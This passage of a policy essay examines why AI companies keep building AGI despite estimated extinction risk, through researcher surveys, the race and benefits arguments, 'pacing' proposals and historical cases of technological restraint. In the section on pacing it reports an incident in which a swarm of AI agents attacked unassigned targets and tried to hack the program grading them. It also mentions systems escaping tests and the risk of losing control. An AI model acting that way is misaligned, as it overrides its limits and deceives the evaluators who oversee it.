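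A much larger survey followed in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Among the 1,321 who answered the extinction question that Kestin and Soares later adapted for Harvard, the median probability was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The paper's 2024 preprint reports that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

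AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes them in detail. The median answer to the same extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

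As at Harvard, the jump in the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers like 5% and 10%, and the median in the combined results only just reached 10%, because 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher. The mean, which rose by about two percentage points, is a better guide to the change.

Neither number is a consensus. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that headlines about the 2023 results were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median, so half of the respondents gave that answer or less. In the 2024 survey, a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes these figures as a sign that "the field can't agree on anything". The respondents do disagree enormously about the size of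 the risk, but at least three-quarters of them put it at 1% or more, and 1% within a century would already reach HSE's limit for risks to the public.

### Opposing a halt despite a 5% risk

A researcher can, without contradiction, give a 5% chance of extinction and still expect AI to do more good than harm. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. According to AI Impacts, nearly half of them also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

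They may not think the danger is close, either. The main extinction question set no deadline, so an answer of 5% could cover several centuries. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,950, which is about a twentieth of the yearly risk implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate but five times HSE's limit for the public. People who expect AGI in the 2060s could oppose a halt today and support one later without contradicting themselves.

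Researchers' forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on the question they are asked. According to Portfolio, researchers in 2024 gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, so policymakers should be cautious about relying on either date.

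The benefits of AGI alone are a weaker reason for refusing a delay than they may seem. The ten-year delay in Noetel's survey would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction and the world has 8 billion people, that reduction of 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million lives on average. Roughly 600 million people die in ten years from all causes. A researcher whose sole concern was saving lives would therefore refuse the delay only if they expected AGI to prevent more than half of those deaths. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

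A delay is harder to justify if it does little to reduce the risk. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4.5% would save 40 million lives on average, and AGI would have to prevent only about one in fifteen deaths during the decade to outweigh that benefit. So researchers who accept the 5% estimate and still oppose a halt may mainly doubt that a halt would work.

Some also fear that restrictions could do harm. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. One of the most common worries among those interviewed was that power would be concentrated in a few hands, and 17 expected AI companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly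 to themselves. Someone with that worry might oppose a halt that exempted governments or pushed the work into secret projects, but support one that covered everyone and that outsiders could verify.

One reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that forecasters may give a low estimate of the risk because they expect governments to ban or seriously restrict dangerous AI. A researcher who gives 5% for that reason might give 30% if nobody intervened, so it would be a mistake to use their 5% as an argument against intervening. The Harvard survey asked people to set aside outside intervention, but the AI Impacts question did not.

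### Who answers, and what they stand to lose

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It used 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. If half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, they were about 5% of everyone invited, and nobody knows what the 90% who did not reply think.

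A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, which would make the field look more worried than it is. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes it less likely that differences between those groups skewed the results, but it can't rule out that worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

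AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different criticism, that the result depends on one question. Each person who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the four versions AI Impacts used and 10% for the other. The wording therefore seems to affect answers about extinction less than answers about timing, but asking respondents more questions doesn't show what non-respondents think.

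Career interests could bias the answers in either direction. People who expect a technology to end in disaster are less likely to make a career of building it, and those who do build it have salaries and reputations at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people optimistic about the field's potential. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, since their work matters more if the danger is real. Some researchers are open about such conflicts. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of interviews covered by the Czech site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

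The same interest could make researchers less willing to support a halt than to report a high risk, since they could lose their jobs in a halt but face no consequences for giving a 10% chance of extinction in an anonymous survey. None of the surveys here separates this motive from a sincere belief that stopping would do more harm than good.

AI Impacts' sample may also miss many of the people closest to the most powerful systems. It drew on authors who had published in academic venues in 2023, and companies at the frontier of AI publish there less and less. At those companies, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools that would make it possible to slow down. The signatories also chose themselves, so the letter doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

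### Answers from before the events of 2026

The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published, and those collected by Dreksler and colleagues are older still. Both predate the AI break-outs of summer 2026. On 5 November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is right, researchers who opposed a halt because AGI seemed distant now have less reason to oppose it.

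The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report by Playtech. Sandle (2026) probably describes the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and writes that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If it is the same survey, more than a tenth wanted to stop, and researchers' support for slowing or stopping was close to the 55% of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good.

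About 64% of the researchers thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effects to be good. AI Impacts had found the same mix of hope and fear three years earlier.

The Cybernews survey is not enough to conclude that researchers have moved towards the public's position. Even if its sample of 103 people were perfectly random, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points, and its questions differed from those in the older surveys. Among its respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so these two groups could give the same answer about slowing down and have very different systems in mind.

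## How do AI company leaders answer "then why build it?"

Company leaders, unlike most AI researchers, could halt their companies' work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

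Other leaders have made the same arguments, some of them since 2015. The arguments support different policies. A halt that bound everyone would solve the problem of a less careful rival, but it would be a mistake if the reason to build AGI is its benefits.

### Someone will build it anyway

On 25 May 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some kind of non-profit holding the technology for the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

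Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship". He replied that Altman's idea was "probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI was founded about six months later, according to Tom's Hardware.

Altman's email didn't explain why he thought AI was unstoppable. He gave his reasons eight years later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that, given the risks, it was worth considering "why we are building this technology at all". They cited the benefits, and also argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers is growing. They thought a halt would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

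OpenAI contributed to the trend it was describing, since it was one of the growing number of developers and its research helped to bring the cost down.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, describes building a potentially very dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic believes it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument depends on that premise, which Amodei seemed to treat as settled that same month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

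### When the race argument works

An example with invented numbers shows how much has to be true for this argument to succeed. Suppose a careful lab would create a 15% risk of extinction if it led the field, and less careful rivals would create a 25% risk if they did. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 25% multiplied by the chance that the rivals build AGI without it. Building is therefore safer only if that chance is above 60%, since 60% of 25% is 15%.

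| Chance that others build it anyway | Risk if the careful lab stays out | Risk if it builds and leads | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 15% | Build |
| 90% | 22.5% | 15% | Build |
| 60% | 15% | 15% | No difference |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15% | Stay out |
| 10% | 2.5% | 15% | Stay out |

The break-even point depends on how much safer the lab is than its rivals. If its own risk were 22% instead of 15%, p would have to exceed 88%. A lab therefore needs to be confident both that others will go ahead and that it is much more careful than they are. Several leaders have been confident of this at once, though they can't all be running the safest company. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were for that reason racing each other to build a superintelligence that served human interests.

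The table also reflects the different starting points of insiders and the public. A lab deciding alone treats p as fixed, while someone who asks why anyone is building AGI wants governments to lower it. If laws and treaties cut p from 90% to 10%, the risk would fall to 2.5%, far lower than any lab in this example could achieve by being careful.

Whether or not governments could do this, labs have some influence over p themselves. They lobby legislators, sign or refuse agreements, and could agree to stop together. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, each company might put p at 90% mainly because of the other. If both stopped, p might be only 40%, which would make the risk 10%, compared with 15% if one of them builds carefully. Each could be right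 to build given what the other is doing, even if together they are making the world more dangerous.

The table leaves out time, which also matters. If the careful lab's absence delayed AGI by several years, researchers could use those years to make even a careless developer's system safer. If that lowered the rivals' risk from 25% to 16%, staying out would be slightly less risky than building even when p is 90% (14.4% against 15%).

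### Adding another runner

The example so far assumes that the careful lab wins the race, but it might lose, and its entry might make everyone hurry. If it has an even chance of winning, and the added competition raises the rivals' risk from 25% to 30%, the overall risk of entering is half of 15% plus half of 30%, or 22.5%. Staying out carries the same risk when p is 90%, so building no longer has an advantage.

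The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly so that Google would not build AGI first. People who had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 then founded Anthropic, and Musk later set up xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor and another reason to believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

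In the same document, Anthropic explained why a cautious company would want powerful models. It expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers could not study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to learn how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also thought that if large models were very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it. The company admitted that this forced "a difficult trade-off", since a safety lab at the frontier might speed up the technology it feared.

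Critics think Anthropic then gave up its restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, summarises the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then released models the company described as advancing it, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. It is hard to verify what impression they gave, but Amodei no longer denies the underlying problem. In November 2026 he wrote that his strategy works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

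Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic sets an example that competitors have to match if they want to keep staff and customers. The strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, he writes, so it differs from Altman's 2015 argument. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then "almost without fail" take more interest in those practices.

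Amodei expects Anthropic's entry to lower its rivals' risk, while critics expect it to raise that risk. If, in the example, entry cut the rivals' risk from 25% to 18%, an even chance of leading would give an overall risk of 16.5%, lower than the 22.5% from staying out. So the case for a careful lab depends at least as much on its effect on competitors as on its own conduct.

Some evidence supports Amodei. When he promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI promised the same almost immediately. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that Anthropic is running two races, towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices, and draws others into both. He considers this a bad trade-off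 because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still set an example, to some extent, without being in the lead.

### The benefits and the cost of waiting

OpenAI's other reason in 2023 was that superintelligence would lead to a much better world, with "astonishing" economic growth and help with problems that people cannot solve alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died a few years before doctors found a cure for his disease, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If AGI would save lives, delaying it means that some people will die whom it could have saved.

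The calculation for the ten-year delay in Noetel's survey works for a delay of any length. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to as many deaths as a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the risk of extinction. A delay of t years therefore saves lives on balance if it reduces that risk by more than 0.75 × t × f percentage points, where f is the share of deaths that AGI would prevent.

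| Share of deaths AGI would prevent | Risk reduction needed for 1 year's delay | For 2 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Half | 0.38 points | 0.75 points | 3.75 points |
| A tenth | 0.08 points | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |

Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if used well, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, as Evan Hubinger estimated. Even on the extreme assumption that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a two-year delay would only have to lower that risk to 8.5% to save as many lives as it lost. Someone who agrees with Amodei about what the extra time could achieve should therefore want to slow down to save lives.

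The argument is much stronger against a permanent ban. Each year of a ban would add to the deaths that AGI could have prevented. If AGI would prevent all deaths, this total would pass the expected deaths from a 10% extinction risk after a little over 13 years. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, this would take about 133 years. People's views of a permanent ban may therefore depend less on the size of the danger than on whether they believe the most extravagant promises about medicine.

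These sums include only people now alive, and adding future generations would again favour caution. Unless AGI stops ageing, counting years of life instead of lives would probably favour caution too, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children.

The calculations also assume that the benefits arrive only with AGI. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the AI of that time would "create tremendous value" with a level of risk similar to that of other internet technologies, and it wanted to exempt such systems from the strict rules it proposed for superintelligence. In November 2026 it credited existing AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments. A ban on superintelligence would leave those systems in use and give up only the benefits that superintelligence would add, and nobody knows how large those are.

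In October 2026 Altman said that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He was answering a question about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026), so he may not have had extinction in mind. Some people doubt the benefits altogether. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) replied that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do because it can do far less now.

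This is a fair complaint about advertising but a weaker argument against building AGI, because the extinction risk is also a prediction about future systems. A sceptic who discounts the promised cures because today's AI is unimpressive should discount the danger for the same reason.

A better objection is that Altman was speaking for the world. Life expectancy and economic growth are measured across whole populations, but the people who gain most from AGI may not be the people who would have refused the risk. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It said it did not know how to arrange this, and it carried on building.

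### "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"

The third reply is that companies will hold back anything dangerous. One parliamentarian whom ControlAI briefed assumed they would. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely. OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), where it said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this.

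A promise to stop is useful only if the company notices the danger in time. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic described optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety methods are nearly good enough, intermediate ones, which need a major scientific effort, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control a system more intelligent than people. It warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as though the worst case might be true unless it had enough evidence to rule it out.

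By that standard, developers should have to prove that AGI is safe before they build it. Amodei's promise reverses that burden, since Anthropic continues until something changes his mind. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. That omission is more serious because Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

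Holding back a release would not be enough either, because a system that can break out of a test can do harm before it is released. Musk suggested in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when the attack happened. This is why Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.

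The promise to stop also conflicts with the race argument. Suppose researchers discover that AGI is twice as dangerous as they thought, so that the careful lab's risk is 30% and its rivals' is 50%. The lab is still safer by the same proportion, so building is still the better choice if p is above 60%. Under the race argument, no news, however bad, is a reason to stop if it is equally bad for every lab. To keep its promise, a company that believes the argument would have to abandon it just when its rivals seemed most dangerous.

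Anthropic answered this in 2023. It wrote that in a pessimistic scenario, its job would be to show the world that safety methods were failing and to "sound the alarm", so that institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. It would then be trying to lower p, which would make the promise consistent, but the plan relies on governments being able to do quickly what the companies have called infeasible.

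### From "why stop?" to pacing

The companies' answer changed in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that the companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He linked his phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' letter of that name.

Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had started to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

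He still thought the 2023 calls to pause had "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, studying the alignment of the early models available then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, whereas today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the 2023 pause letter called for time to write shared safety rules under outside audit, which didn't require a more capable model. The first two steps of Amodei's plan are to place independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and to set common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. These steps closely resemble what the letter called for three and a half years earlier. His third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the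 extent possible.

Amodei's competitors agreed quickly, at least in principle. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", Altman wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Three days after the essay, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto, while President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

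Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluators, and Musk named no policy.

Altman's later statements show how far he had moved from his 2015 email. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* relays a report in The Information that he described three futures to OpenAI's staff in October. One, which he seemed to favour, was an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency. Another, which he named after Hassabis, would merge the leading labs into a shared organisation like CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, which he called terrible, one company would use self-improving AI to pull ahead and then "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips its competitors need.

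On 30 November, Sam Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". OpenAI argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too much smarter than those overseeing it. It proposed a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. It suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four.

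### How pacing differs from not building

Amodei wrote in September, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still expects AGI to arrive, but somewhat later and after more checks. Of the four degrees of restraint, his plan combines regulation with a slowdown. It also includes a limited conditional pause, because authorities could block a particular model that failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI's limits are closer to a conditional pause on superintelligence in general, but Altman expects those limits to rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improve.

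Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller research projects. It will wait longer if its security and alignment are not good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will not use a new frontier model to make its successor more capable for the first 14 days after training, so that people have time to examine the new model.

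Amodei wants the law to extend that wait to between 60 and 90 days, with a regulator able to prolong it. Even if training took no time, waits of that length would limit companies to four to six generations of models a year. This would prevent an overnight intelligence explosion, but it might not slow companies much compared with today. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, likewise said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

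Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, compared pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff.

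Pacing is roughly what Americans who want AI slowed down but not stopped asked for, if it does slow AI down. It doesn't satisfy the 64% in the Bryson Gillette survey who would not allow superhuman AI under current conditions. They want proof of safety first, and under Amodei's plan companies keep working towards superhuman AI while they look for that proof.

Mowshowitz, taking up a request by the blogger Scott Alexander, asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer would help show how much the race argument matters to the companies. If he would, then China and other rivals are the real obstacle, and Anthropic should be working for a treaty. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, and he should defend those directly. Amodei's two essays on pacing leave this unclear, since he calls a pause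 "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives reasons for both at once.

### The commercial motive

All these arguments imply that the speaker's company should keep building its main product. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak found *Core views on AI safety* unpersuasive partly for this reason. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", which the document did not discuss. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

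OpenAI's history shows how those incentives can grow. In his 2015 email, Altman imagined a non-profit, though one that gave its staff start-up-style pay. OpenAI later explained that its structure "would have to evolve to attract the capital necessary for the mission". If the mission requires being first, the company needs billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. A company that enters the race for unselfish reasons can then find itself financially unable to leave.

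By the end of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook India noted that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single round. Amodei's November essay called for caution, but it also worked as an advertisement. In it he mentioned that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. In his January essay, he had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", though Quartz thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement".

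Company leaders' financial motives don't make their arguments false. If there is a 90% chance that rivals will build AGI, that chance is the same whether or not Altman profits from citing it. But the race argument relies on two estimates that outsiders can't easily check: the chance that others will go ahead, and how much safer the lab is than its rivals. People with a fortune at stake are likely to overestimate both, and either error strengthens the case for building. The benefits argument is less vulnerable to this bias because anyone can do the arithmetic with their own assumptions.

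The companies can point to sacrifices. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and Brockman said it had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Delaying a new model by six weeks just before a share sale also suggests that a company cares about more than money.

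Support for a coordinated slowdown is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the leading companies would stay in the lead and spend less on the race. Amodei himself argues that if everyone slows down together, companies can do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The companies' lobbying is more revealing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, says that Anthropic has used its influence in favour of only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and he promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose such legislation in practice. He suggests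 that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

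## Is it true that AGI cannot be stopped?

The race argument depends on the claim that nobody can stop AGI because no agreement to stop could hold. According to this claim, AGI would be so valuable that somebody would always want to build it, rivals would break any promise not to, and nobody would catch them until it was too late.

The answer depends largely on how long the stop has to last. Nobody can guarantee that AGI will not be built for a thousand years. But if a company argues that it should build AGI now because AGI cannot be stopped, it has to show that governments could not delay AGI even for the few years that researchers might use to make it safer.

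### Technologies people gave up or put off

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that others considered inevitable, and describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint works because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were.

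Maas's collection may also exaggerate how often restraint works. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous, and early electric cars, whose decline he attributes to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries explain that decline at least as well. He admits that the motives are often hard to separate. In an online comment, he put his preliminary list at about 160 candidates and said many needed much more investigation.

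The table compares five cases in biology and climate science.

| Technology | What people gave up | How tempting it was | Who enforced the limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Very tempting to scientists, but with little money at stake yet | Scientists themselves | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by safety rules |
| Human reproductive cloning | Cloned children | Little demand | National laws and medical norms | Since the late 1990s, with no confirmed birth |
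| Heritable genome editing | Children with edited DNA | Some demand, though embryo screening can prevent many of the same diseases | National laws and medical norms | Until a scientist broke it in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Developing and stockpiling them | Less tempting to states that had nuclear weapons | Each government policed itself | In the US, since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
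| Solar geoengineering | Small outdoor tests | Huge benefits for the world, small ones for the team | Campaigners, Indigenous groups and sceptical scientists | Suspended in 2021 and cancelled in 2024, but Britain now funds other outdoor tests |

The 1974 moratorium is the clearest success. Leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments because the altered bacteria might spread disease, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. But they asked for a delay of only a few months, and the field was so small that its leaders could settle the next steps at one conference. Companies had hardly begun to invest in the technique.

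Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer, even though the United States has no federal law against it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle. But few people want a clone, so this is weak evidence about AGI, which many companies and governments want.

Genome editing shows what happens when one person does want to go ahead. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court jailed him for three years. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the girls were born, and a similar punishment for building AGI might come too late to matter.

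The Soviet Union is the best example of deliberate cheating. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty did not provide for inspections. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Rivals can therefore break an agreement and hide it for many years, at least if nobody has the right to inspect them.

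### A cancelled experiment

No country has tried solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Opponents of geoengineering have mostly blocked the research that would have to come before its use. The subject was taboo until 2006, and scientists published only one or two papers about it a year. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, the number rose above 50 by 2009. Opponents then concentrated on outdoor tests. A Harvard project aimed to release small amounts of material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The researchers planned to test the equipment in Kiruna, Sweden, in 2021 without releasing any material,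 but suspended even that test after environmental and Indigenous groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024, as Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reported.

This limit is now weakening. Campaigners delayed outdoor tests for several years but did not end them. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), reports that a British government-sponsored agency will support five small outdoor experiments, and that commercial and philanthropic funders put more than $60 million into the field in 2025. Meanwhile, the campaigner Church (2026) reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that the EU's governments called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026.

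### Who was really tempted?

AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that not using such trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost at least $1 trillion and led to at least 100,000 deaths.

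Ethics boards prevented those trials. People blame a board if a trial it approved kills a volunteer, but hardly anyone blames it for the lives a forbidden trial would have saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests considering a similar model for AI. An AI regulator with the same incentives would be hard to rush, but it might also refuse systems that were safe enough.

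The same essay identifies the main weakness of this evidence, which is that a technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world but little to anyone in a position to use it. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of around $10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the global benefit. Pfizer could not have collected the full value of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. An AI company, by contrast, can charge for its model, and the government that hosts it can use the model for intelligence and war. None of the other cases combined as much private profit with as much military value.

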